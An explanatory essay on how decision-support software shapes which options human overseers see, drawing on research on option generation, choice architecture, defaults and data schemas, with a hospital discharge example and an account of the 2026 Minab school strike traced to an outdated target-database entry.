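# How decision-support AI shapes the options its human overseers consider

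## What decision-support AI does before a person decides

A decision-support system is software that provides information about possible actions, or proposes, filters or scores them, while a person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to plan treatment, banks to assess loans and armed forces to plan operations. Older systems gave managers tables and forecasts drawn from company data, while newer ones often contain a language model that can write a whole plan. The overseer is the person who must approve, correct or choose among the system's proposals.

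The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the phrase is too vague to mean much in practice. They want to know instead who is involved, what that person can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything.

What the overseer can see depends on work done before the choice. *DARE*, Chatzimparmpas and Dimara's design framework for software that supports loosely structured decisions, describes two stages before a decision: gathering and structuring information, and creating alternatives. A decision-support system can take over some or all of the work in both stages.

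### One patient, five steps

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure has come into the same hospital four times in five months, short of breath each time. The ward treats her, she improves and goes home, and then she comes back. The hospital has software that drafts discharge plans, and a doctor must approve a plan before she leaves.

The software starts from the patient's record, which has fields for diagnoses, drugs, test results and past admissions, but none for her living conditions. She lives alone on the third floor and keeps her pills loose in a biscuit tin. A visiting nurse would notice the tin within five minutes, but nothing in the record points towards a home visit, and the system has no code for ordering one.

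Next the software produces possible actions. Suppose its designers trained it on the hospital's past discharge plans, which mostly add treatment or monitoring, such as a higher dose, another clinic appointment, or a daily phone call. It produces twelve options of that kind. None involves stopping a drug, although the patient takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller for her knee, which can make the body retain fluid.

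A filter then removes options that break a rule, such as a rule excluding anything that cannot start within seven days. The local rehabilitation unit has a ten-day wait, so the filter removes it. A doctor who knew about the unit might have phoned to argue for an earlier start.

The software gives each surviving candidate a risk score, which estimates the likelihood of a stated bad outcome, here her return to hospital within thirty days. A long talk about whether she wants more hospital treatment at all may help her most, but its effect on thirty-day returns is unknown, so the software ranks it at the bottom. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara observe that even tools built to weigh several criteria assume that people can specify those criteria in advance. In this hospital, someone chose the thirty-day target years before she fell ill. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential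 Decisions*, lists such translations, including need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, and stresses that each one involves a value judgement as well as a technical one.

Finally, the software displays the three top-ranked plans that fit on the screen, with the first already ticked and a button marked "Approve". Keeping the patient in hospital for one more night ranked fourth, so it isn't shown. The doctor, who has eleven other patients to see, reads the three plans, picks the second and approves it.

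Nobody overruled the doctor, who could have typed in a home visit by hand. Real products combine some of these steps, and a language model can do all five in a single reply. Most of the removals are also defensible, because a screen listing two hundred actions, nearly all useless, would help no one.

The *option set* is every action open to the overseer, including the home visit, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The *menu* is what the system displays, here three plans. The *consideration set* is what the overseer thinks about before choosing, and it may differ from the menu. A doctor who has chatted with the patient's neighbour may think of a home visit without the system suggesting it, while a tired doctor may consider only the plan with the tick. How much the menu limits the consideration set is an empirical question, and it probably varies a lot between settings.

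### Choosing badly and never seeing

Suppose the ticked plan raises the dose of a drug that the patient's blood test, shown on the same screen, rules out, and the doctor approves it anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Ji, drawing on earlier work about human control of algorithms, notes that it can occur even when a person keeps formal authority. The doctor had all the information needed to catch the error, so a warning or a second reviewer could have prevented it.

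Leaving out the home visit is a different kind of failure. The doctor can study the three plans carefully, choose the best one, and still send the patient home to the biscuit tin, with nothing on the screen to contradict the choice. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of the system does little to help, because everything it displayed may be true. The usual audits, such as counting how often doctors override the system or checking whether the top plan was better than the other two, would also miss the problem.

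A shorter list of plans leaves more time for each one, which should mean fewer mistakes among those shown, but it also leaves more plans out.

### Why use such a system at all

People have limited time and attention for finding options. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how organisations decide, made this point in the 1950s. Economics textbooks describe a rational chooser who starts with every alternative, but real people have to search for theirs. Because searching takes effort, they tend to stop once they find something that seems good enough, which Simon called satisficing. This is often sensible, since a doctor who spent an hour looking for one more plan would have less time for other patients. Software makes the search faster and easier, which is a real benefit, but people who get a decent list in two seconds may also stop looking sooner than they would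 have without it.

The fair comparison for a menu is therefore what the same doctor would have thought of without it in the same ten minutes. An ideal doctor who sees every option is not a useful benchmark, because no such doctor exists.

Much of the research uses another benchmark, complementarity, which means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairs also tended to lose where the AI was stronger than the person and to gain where it was not. Failing this demanding test does not show that the software did harm. If the doctor alone would choose the right plan in 70 of 100 cases, the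 software alone in 85 and the two together in 80, the pair fails the test, but ten more patients get the right plan than would have without the software.

### What people think of on their own

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma spent six years studying how well people generate options without help, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarised the results, and *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) later addressed the subject in a psychology journal.

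In the main experiment, students played representatives on the university's parking committee. They listed every action they could think of that might ease the parking shortage, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into general approaches and variations, and had other people rate how good each action was. The typical student listed 11.2 actions. Of these, 4.4 had any positive value, and about 2.5 scored above 45 on a scale where the best action got 100. The pooled list had 25 actions that scored above 45. The best-rated action, improving the trolley and transit systems, occurred to 7% of the students. A high-rise car park occurred to 63%, but the student newspaper was publicizing that idea heavily at the time, so even these unaided students had an option suggested to them.

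Payment barely helped in a follow-up study, where the researchers offered some students up to a dollar for each good action and others fifty cents for each action of any quality. The students paid by quantity did somewhat better, but every group still produced only two or three good actions. When the researchers asked how many good actions remained to be found, the median guesses ran from 2.5 to 3, and people in another study guessed four or five. The actual number was more than twenty. Gettys compared the condition to high blood pressure, a "silent" disease that the patient does not notice, and blamed memory for both the omissions and people's failure to notice them. A search that does not bring the missing actions to mind also leaves people with no sense that anything is missing.

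The pooled list is a demanding standard, since no single student should be expected to match the whole group and a parking committee doesn't need 25 good plans. But the committee would presumably want the best plan, and 93% of the students missed it. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied important decisions from people's own lives. They found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they overlooked were, on average, just as good as the ones they identified. This gives reason to doubt that people mostly overlook options they would have rejected anyway.

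Some people think of many more options than others. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked twelve graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting good students, and got about 33 actions from each. Expertise may not explain this result, because in a second experiment the same students also excelled on a problem where their expertise should have been of little use. They had scored about twice as high as undergraduates on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. Engelmann and Gettys left open whether expertise played a part. Experts did less well at diagnosis. When the Oklahoma group asked car mechanics for possible causes of a fault, the mechanics, too, left many out and were too confident in their lists.

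In one of the group's experiments, four people talking together did about as well at listing explanations as 1.8 people working separately and pooling their lists. A hospital team that discusses a case together may therefore come up with fewer explanations than if its members worked separately and pooled theirs.

Software doesn't have to do much to improve on this, and in 1979 the same laboratory built a decision-support system that succeeded. The researchers stored lists of explanations that many people had given for single pieces of evidence. When a new problem came up, a computer searched the lists and suggested explanations common to most or all of them. The system showed people more explanations than they would have found alone, and both experts and novices improved substantially.

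Another Oklahoma result suggests that the form of the help matters. People who received a general strategy, such as "reduce the demand", could usually turn it into particular actions. People who received a particular action rarely worked back to the strategy behind it, so they rarely found other actions that would serve it. If this holds for problems other than campus parking, a list of finished discharge plans is a poor prompt for further thought. The suggestion "Find out what happens at home" might have helped the woman with the biscuit tin more than three complete plans did.

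### Power over what comes up

Political scientists had run into a version of the same problem two decades earlier. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Robert Dahl judged people's influence largely by how often they got important policies adopted or blocked those of others. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argued that this measures only one face of power. People also exercise power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from ever coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called limiting decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". Those who dominate may be unaware of it, they wrote, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. The idea therefore carries over easily to software, where whoever left out the field for home circumstances almost certainly had no hidden motive.

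Bachrach and Baratz's observation about agendas applies to decision-support AI, but their definition of power does not. In their 1963 article, they reserved the word "power" for cases where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty, and a discharge screen doesn't threaten anyone with a penalty.

Dahl objected that a claim of hidden domination cannot be confirmed without examining concrete cases in which people made key decisions. This objection is serious because an issue that never arose is hard to observe. The difficulty is smaller for menus than it was for New Haven, because someone can independently list the available actions, as Gettys did by pooling, and compare the menu with that list.

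Counting approvals doesn't show how much control people have over the decisions they approve. New Haven had a citizens' commission that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was virtually powerless, but Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor proposed only what it would accept. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors approve 98% of the plans their software recommends, they may have stopped thinking, the designers may have tuned the software so closely to the doctors' wishes that there is little to refuse, or the plans may simply be good. The doctors have full authority to say no in all three cases, so that authority doesn't by itself show that they are in control either.

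## How the way options are listed changes what people choose

A menu's choice architecture is how it lists, groups, orders and pre-selects options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). Every menu has a choice architecture, even if nobody planned it. In the hospital example, the three discharge plans were listed in a certain order, with a tick beside the first. Psychologists and survey researchers have spent decades varying details like these and comparing what people choose. Some of the experiments test whether people notice that an option is missing from a list, and failing to notice is the more worrying problem for an overseer. Others test how a list affects which of its options people choose.

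### The car that would not start

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how something can fail. The failure goes at the top, with its main causes below it and more specific causes below those. For *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein drew one for a car that will not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each.

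Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw a version with three of the six branches cut off. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who kept the missing causes in mind should therefore have moved those failures into "other". The three researchers later gave the figures in a chapter on how people perceive risk, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

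| Who | Branches cut | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

People attributed most of the failures from the omitted causes to the causes still listed. In the first group of students, the share of failures attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed.

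The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people. That seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved only about two fifths of the missing share into "other", but students with the same branches cut moved about a sixth. With 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, it is hard to say how much their experience helped.

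A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a cut tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If the same thing happens on a hospital ward, leaving "cannot manage her pills at home" off a list of reasons for readmission would hide that cause and also make the patient look safer to send home.

A more charitable reading is that the students trusted the diagram. People generally assume that whoever draws up a list has put the important things on it, and they are usually right. Some students may also have counted a dead starter motor as a battery problem, since the symptoms are similar. Both explanations probably account for part of the effect. For an overseer, though, misplaced trust in a list has much the same result as forgetting what it lacks. The general warning that the list was incomplete did not prevent either.

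### The "other" box

Many forms allow for missing options by adding a space for anything else. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how well this works in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Others heard a list of four problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The researchers had picked these because people rarely mentioned them, and told respondents they could name a different problem.

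Only 2.4% of people named one of the four problems when the question was open, compared with 60% when the four were listed. The share naming public schools rose from 1.2% to 32%. People given the list were still free to name another problem, which took only a few words. A doctor who wants to order a home visit that isn't on the screen has to stop, type it out and perhaps explain it, while approving a listed plan takes one click. A write-in box on a real form may therefore work even less well than the survey's spoken invitation to name another problem.

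Answers chosen from a list can reflect people's opinions better than open answers, because the list may include things they wouldn't have thought to mention. Schuman and Scott also asked which national or world events or changes of the previous fifty years had been most important. About 1% volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it from a list. People who hear the word "events" probably think of wars and assassinations, and may not realise that an invention counts. *Other Problems with Polls*, a page in an online psychology textbook, describes a similar experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser about what children most need to learn. When "to think for themselves" was listed, 61.5% of people chose it, but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words gave a similar answer. It seems unlikely that the rest of that group had considered independent thought and rejected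 it.

So a list can help people consider good options they would have overlooked, such as the trolley improvements that nearly all the Oklahoma students missed. But it also makes people less likely to mention options it leaves out. Which effect matters more depends on what the designers put on the list, and that is hard for the person reading it to judge.

These were low-stakes questions, and a doctor who already has a firm view about a patient may be harder to sway than someone answering a survey. But the cut tree misled even the mechanics, who knew a great deal about cars.

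### Splitting and merging categories

The way a list divides up the possibilities can influence people even when the list is complete. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied this effect, called partition dependence, in probability judgements. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal chance, then adjust too little for what they know.

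Suppose a form lists four possible causes of a patient's breathlessness. Someone with no other information would start by giving each a 25% chance. If the designer splits one cause into two, each of the five lines starts at 20%, so the divided cause starts at 40% in total. A person who adjusts too little from these starting points will give that cause a higher probability than before. The fault-tree researchers had already seen a similar effect, in which a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two.

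Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They also argued that earlier explanations of the fault-tree result, including the trust and ambiguity described above, could not fully account for their findings. If they are right, reminding people about missing causes would solve only part of the problem.

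The way options are grouped also changes how people divide money. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among families in six income brackets. One version had five brackets up to $75,000 and one above it. The other had one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. Families earning up to $75,000 got 95.9% of the money in the first version and 47.7% in the second.

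Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, with 121 people at Wesleyan University, mostly students. The university had recently ended its policy of admitting students without regard to their ability to pay, which had led to protests, so the team thought that people there might have views strong enough to resist the effect of the brackets. The effect was still large, with shares of 94.7% and 49.4%, and the brackets swayed students who received aid about as much as everyone else.

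In a second experiment, the team showed people both sets of brackets and had them use the last digit of their student number to find out which set to fill in. Although this made it obvious that the brackets were arbitrary, the effect was still clear. This suggests that explaining a menu's design to overseers may not be enough to protect them from its influence.

Xing and colleagues also describe a study closer to the hospital example, in which primary care providers read about a patient and chose a treatment. The providers chose the more aggressive treatments less often when the form grouped them together than when it listed each one separately. By the same logic, a menu with three lines for drug changes and one for "help at home" may make a doctor more likely to choose a drug change.

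Fox and colleagues (2005) reported that people's choice of sweets depended on how the researchers divided the sweets among bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, found no such effect in three attempts, although they did not dispute partition dependence in general. Li and Feldman later replicated the 2005 paper successfully.

The wording of a question can also suggest how to divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In a 2003 paper, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people given the first kind of wording judged the event more probable and were more willing to take a risky bet (23% versus 11%). Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated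 four of the studies with 603 Americans. Most of the effects on probability judgements replicated but were weaker, and there was no consistent support for the effect on bets, so wording may change what people believe without reliably changing what they choose.

### Defaults and decoys

The tick beside the first discharge plan makes it the default, the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. The default to donate gave almost the same result as asking people directly, while the default not to donate cut the share of donors nearly in half.

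Defaults also affect what doctors prescribe. In *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options* (2016), Patel and colleagues studied a change to the prescribing software of a Pennsylvania health system. The new version replaced brand-name drugs with their cheaper generic equivalents unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. Few people would object to that result, since doctors could still prescribe whatever they liked and the change saved money without taking up their time.

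The influence of a pre-selected option is less comfortable when the decision is personal. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Halpern and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients a form for recording what care they would want near the end of life. With comfort already selected as the goal, 77% chose comfort. With nothing selected, 61% did, and with living as long as possible selected, 43% did. Changing the pre-selected goal shifted the share choosing comfort by as much as 34 percentage points, even though people would seem likely to have settled views about how they want to die.

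A decoy is an option that hardly anyone wants but that makes a similar option look better. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the psychologist Dan Ariely describes offering 100 students magazine subscriptions. Given a choice between the web edition for $59 and print plus web for $125, 68 took the web edition and 32 took the bundle. When he added print alone, also for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 took the bundle.

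This effect is less reliable than the anecdote suggests. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mostly when every feature of the options was given as a number. It usually disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Decision-support software tends to show options as rows of numbers, so the effect may still occur there.

An extra option can also lead people to choose none of the options. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir described a patient with arthritis to family doctors. The doctors were less likely to prescribe a new drug when two suitable drugs were available than when only one was. Adding a reasonable plan to a menu can therefore have unintended effects and doesn't automatically make the menu safer.

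### How much of this survives

Thaler and Sunstein called a change to choice architecture a nudge if it predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing the costs. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 effects from over 200 studies, covering more than two million people. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, meaning the average person who is nudged does more of the desired behaviour than about two thirds of people who aren't.

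Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied within months in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022). Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so an average of published results is too high. Mertens and colleagues had seen signs of this in their own data. Maier's team used several models of how the selection might work to estimate the average effect with unpublished results included, and got 0.04, which is close to zero.

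Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing results in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by collecting every trial, published or not, from two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. Nudges in academic journals had raised the take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials. However, the units mostly redesigned letters and messages, and seldom had the chance to change a default.

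The reply by Maier and colleagues seriously weakens the case that nudges in general work well. It matters less for menus, because the average combines very different kinds of nudges. Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into those that change the information people get, those that change the structure of the choice, and those that help people follow through, such as reminders. Maier's team found evidence against an average effect for information and follow-through nudges, but the evidence on structure nudges was inconclusive. Structure nudges include defaults and changes to the range or grouping of options, such as decoys. Maier's team also allowed that some individual nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

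The dispute does not cover the fault-tree experiment, the open and closed survey questions, or Fox and Clemen's work on probabilities, because these studies measured what people judged or answered and did not try to nudge them into better behaviour. Publication bias could still have inflated any of these results, but the reply did not test them, and the financial-aid result has a close replication of nearly the same size. Of the effects described here, decoys seem to have the weakest evidence. The evidence for defaults looks much stronger, at least where the default takes effect automatically and the doctor has no strong reason to change it.

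### Pointing to a decision or giving the answer

Instead of showing a list of options, the software could tell an overseer that a decision deserves care and leave the search for options to them. In an article for the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment that compared the two approaches in chess, where a computer's advice is extremely accurate and the quality of a move is easy to measure.

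About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked such moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the remaining games, the players had no help.

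Players who were shown the best move made better moves at that moment, but on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who received only a warning slowed down and thought harder. Their immediate move improved less, but they also played better afterwards.

The researchers call the decline after a recommended move the "uncharted waters" effect, and attribute it to a break in the player's train of thought and a drop in effort. The decline probably also has a simpler cause. A strong move often depends on a plan several moves deep, and a player who receives the move without the plan has to continue from a position they would not have chosen and may not understand, which effort alone wouldn't fix. A doctor who approves a treatment plan written by software could face the same difficulty if the patient reacts badly two days later and the doctor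 has to work out what the plan was meant to achieve.

Players still did better with either a warning or the best move than with no help. Experts gained more from seeing the move, but the warning alone gave them more than 70% of that benefit. Weaker players gained less from a warning, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't find the good move.

An attention signal has one clear advantage for the problem of missing options, because it doesn't give anyone a menu. The chess player still has every legal move to consider. But chess players can see the whole board, and a warning about a patient's discharge would not show the doctor the biscuit tin. The doctor would also still face the ordinary limits of unaided search, and Poulidis and colleagues note that warnings need time and effort to work. They think a reliable recommendation may be the better choice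 when people are rushed or worn out, as a doctor with eleven other patients to see often is.

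## How data schemas limit what a system can show

The doctor in the hospital example never saw the biscuit tin because the patient's record had no place for it. Whoever designed the record had decided years earlier what it could hold, by setting its data schema, the fixed plan of a database. A schema sets which kinds of thing the database covers, which fields each kind has, and which values people may enter in each field. For example, a website that requires a postcode for every order has a schema that doesn't fit customers from countries without postcodes.

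Decision-support software can sort, count and compare the information people enter, but however well it is built, it cannot use information that its schema has no field for.

### How a schema is built

The software company Palantir sells a data platform called Foundry, whose central component is called the Ontology. In computing, an ontology is a schema that also defines how things relate to each other and, in some products, what people can do to them.

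Palantir's *Core concepts* compares the parts of its data schema to ordinary tables. An object type is a kind of thing or event and corresponds to a whole table. A single object is a row, and its properties are the columns. A link type defines a relationship between two object types, such as flights and the airports they leave from. In an example from Palantir's *Types reference*, Airport is an object type, London Heathrow is an object of that type, and its properties include a name and a country.

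Designers can also restrict the values a field accepts, for example to valid email addresses or to a fixed list. Suppose a hospital adds a field for who the patient lives with, with the options "partner", "other family" and "care home". A clerk admitting a woman who lives alone must pick something false or leave the field blank, and a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

The Ontology also has action types, which Palantir's *Action types* defines as sets of changes to the data that a user can make at once, together with rules about who may make them and what else should happen. The company's example is "Assign Employee". Once someone has set it up, a user such as a member of the human resources staff can enter an employee's new role in a standard form. The software then links the employee to a new manager, notifies the old and new managers, and checks that the user has the authority to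 make the change.

An action in this sense is an edit to the data, which may then trigger something in the world, such as a message. People can still act outside the software, as when the doctor phones someone, but the software can't offer a phone call as an option unless someone has defined it.

If the hospital ran on a system like this, the options for the woman with heart failure might look as follows:

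| Action | Place in the schema | Can the software search for it? | Score it? | Propose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a drug dose | "Change prescription" action, with drug and dose fields | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the painkiller | Same action and fields | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a nurse to her home | None | No | No | No |

The software cannot score home visits because the data has no code for them. To score an action, the software compares outcomes for past patients who received it with outcomes for those who did not. Nurses may have made dozens of home visits last year, but the data does not distinguish the patients they visited from everyone else. If the visits kept people out of hospital, the data may show fewer admissions, but it does not link them to the visits.

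The painkiller case is different because the schema could record stopping the drug as an option. The software left that option out because of its training, so changing the schema would not have fixed the omission.

Language models loosen the limit somewhat. A model that reads free text might find a nurse's note about the biscuit tin and recommend a home visit in prose. But somebody has to have written the note, and the doctor has to arrange the visit some other way, because the screen has no button for it. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) working through the same Ontology. If an agent can change things only through the listed actions, it can't do anything the designers haven't allowed. That is a good reason to have a list, but it also prevents the agent from ordering the home visit.

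It is safer to describe Palantir's Ontology as a complete picture of what somebody has mapped than as "a complete picture of an organization's world", which is what the company writes that it creates. An organisation can extend the Ontology, since Palantir's documentation explains how to create new types, and it decides who has permission to do so. In a hospital, though, a visiting nurse who notices the need for a new field is unlikely to be able to add it.

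### Categories and what they leave out

The best-known study of this problem, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), argues that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing a classification once it is part of their forms and routines. Bowker and Star thought categories were unavoidable, but they wanted people to see them as the result of choices that someone could have made differently.

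One of Bowker and Star's cases closely resembles the home visit. Hospital records had plenty of room for doctors' orders but very little for what nurses did, so administrators could not easily count nursing work or pay for it. A team at the University of Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification, a long list of things nurses do that even included using humour with patients. The list made nursing work visible, but also easier to monitor and cut. Bowker and Star describe the designers as caught between making nursing comparable across hospitals, making it visible, and leaving nurses some control over it. Once a home visit has a code, a system can include it on a menu, but a manager can also set a time limit for it.

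Bowker and Star also looked at leftover categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified". The fault-tree experiments showed that people underestimate how much belongs in such categories. These categories also limit software, because every entry in one has the same code. A hundred entries marked "other reason for readmission" might include forty for patients who could not manage their pills, and no program could find those forty from the code alone.

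In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined what happens when people act on a simplified record. He argued that governments cannot tax, conscript or help people they cannot keep track of, so they make society "legible" with fixed surnames, standard measures and land maps. His opening example is from late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials began to measure a forest by the timber it would yield. Their tables left out the fodder, berries, medicinal plants and game that villagers took from it. Foresters then cleared the mixed woods and planted rows of a single species, so the forest came to resemble the tables. The first planting grew very well, but the second did much worse because the clearing had destroyed things the soil depended on, which nobody had been counting.

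Something similar could happen in the hospital. If managers fund only what has a code, the visiting nurses will eventually lose their jobs. The home visit then disappears from the option set as well as the menu, and even a doctor who thinks of it unprompted can no longer order it.

Scott chose his cases from disasters, which makes simplification look worse than it is overall. He acknowledged that the records a state might use to round up a minority are also the ones it needs to provide welfare.

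### The practical case for schemas

Schemas give people shared definitions. If one ward counts a patient sliding out of a chair as a fall and another doesn't, their fall counts won't show which ward is safer. Palantir's Ontology lets designers define a property once and use it across many object types, so it means the same thing in each. A language model reading free-text notes from both wards would have to guess what each ward meant by a fall.

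Schemas also make decisions easier to check afterwards. In Palantir's system, each action is a single transaction with rules about who may carry it out, so an auditor has a definite event to look for. An arrangement made over the phone may leave no trace. Schemas save time too, because software can check every hospital patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations almost instantly if drugs and doses are in their proper fields.

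A field can even bring an option to mind, as the lists in the survey experiments did. If the admission form required nurses to record who helps the patient with her pills, they would have to ask every time, including when they would not otherwise have thought of it.

### How a record can go wrong

A record can mislead an overseer if its schema has no field for a relevant fact, or if the field exists but holds an old value. Heart-failure patients gain weight as fluid builds up, so a doctor who sees a patient's weight from her previous admission may think she is doing better than she is. A record can also mislead when someone has entered the correct information in a system that isn't connected to the one the overseer uses. For example, a community nurse might have noted in software the hospital can't read that the patient had stopped taking one of her tablets.

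These failures need different repairs. Adding a field would make room for the community nurse's note, but the patient's recorded weight would stay out of date until someone weighed her again and updated it. An experienced doctor may notice the gap left by a missing field, but has less reason to doubt an old value that appears in the right place and format.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while classes were in session. Video and fragments pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the United States has and Iran does not. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible.

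Sources differ on the death toll. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* gives a figure of at least 165. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

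The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security adds that the school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink, and that it had had an online presence for years.

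The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For this site, one of the Post's sources thought that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Neither had changed the entry. According to Just Security, Central Command officers worked out coordinates for the strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated label, without checking it against current images or intelligence.

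The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the school and flagged the changes in 2019, seven years earlier. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, which still described a naval facility.

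The field held an old value, and the correction was in a system that did not feed into it. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If that is right, they were taken around 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer images might have helped, though the old ones should have been enough to raise a question about the site. But a reviewer who starts from the label "naval facility" has little reason to ask what a painted sports field is for.

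Several people should have been able to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that military lawyers normally examine the target list, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. But as Just Security points out, lawyers who start from the wrong label will reach the wrong answer. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

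Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the officers knew that some of their records were unreliable, even if they did not know that this one was.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Somebody presumably approved this strike, although the Post could not establish who. But that person was deciding whether to hit a naval facility. Unlike the hospital's missing home visit, this error added an option that should not have been there. The approver could have refused the strike at any time, but nothing in the record would have given them a reason to.

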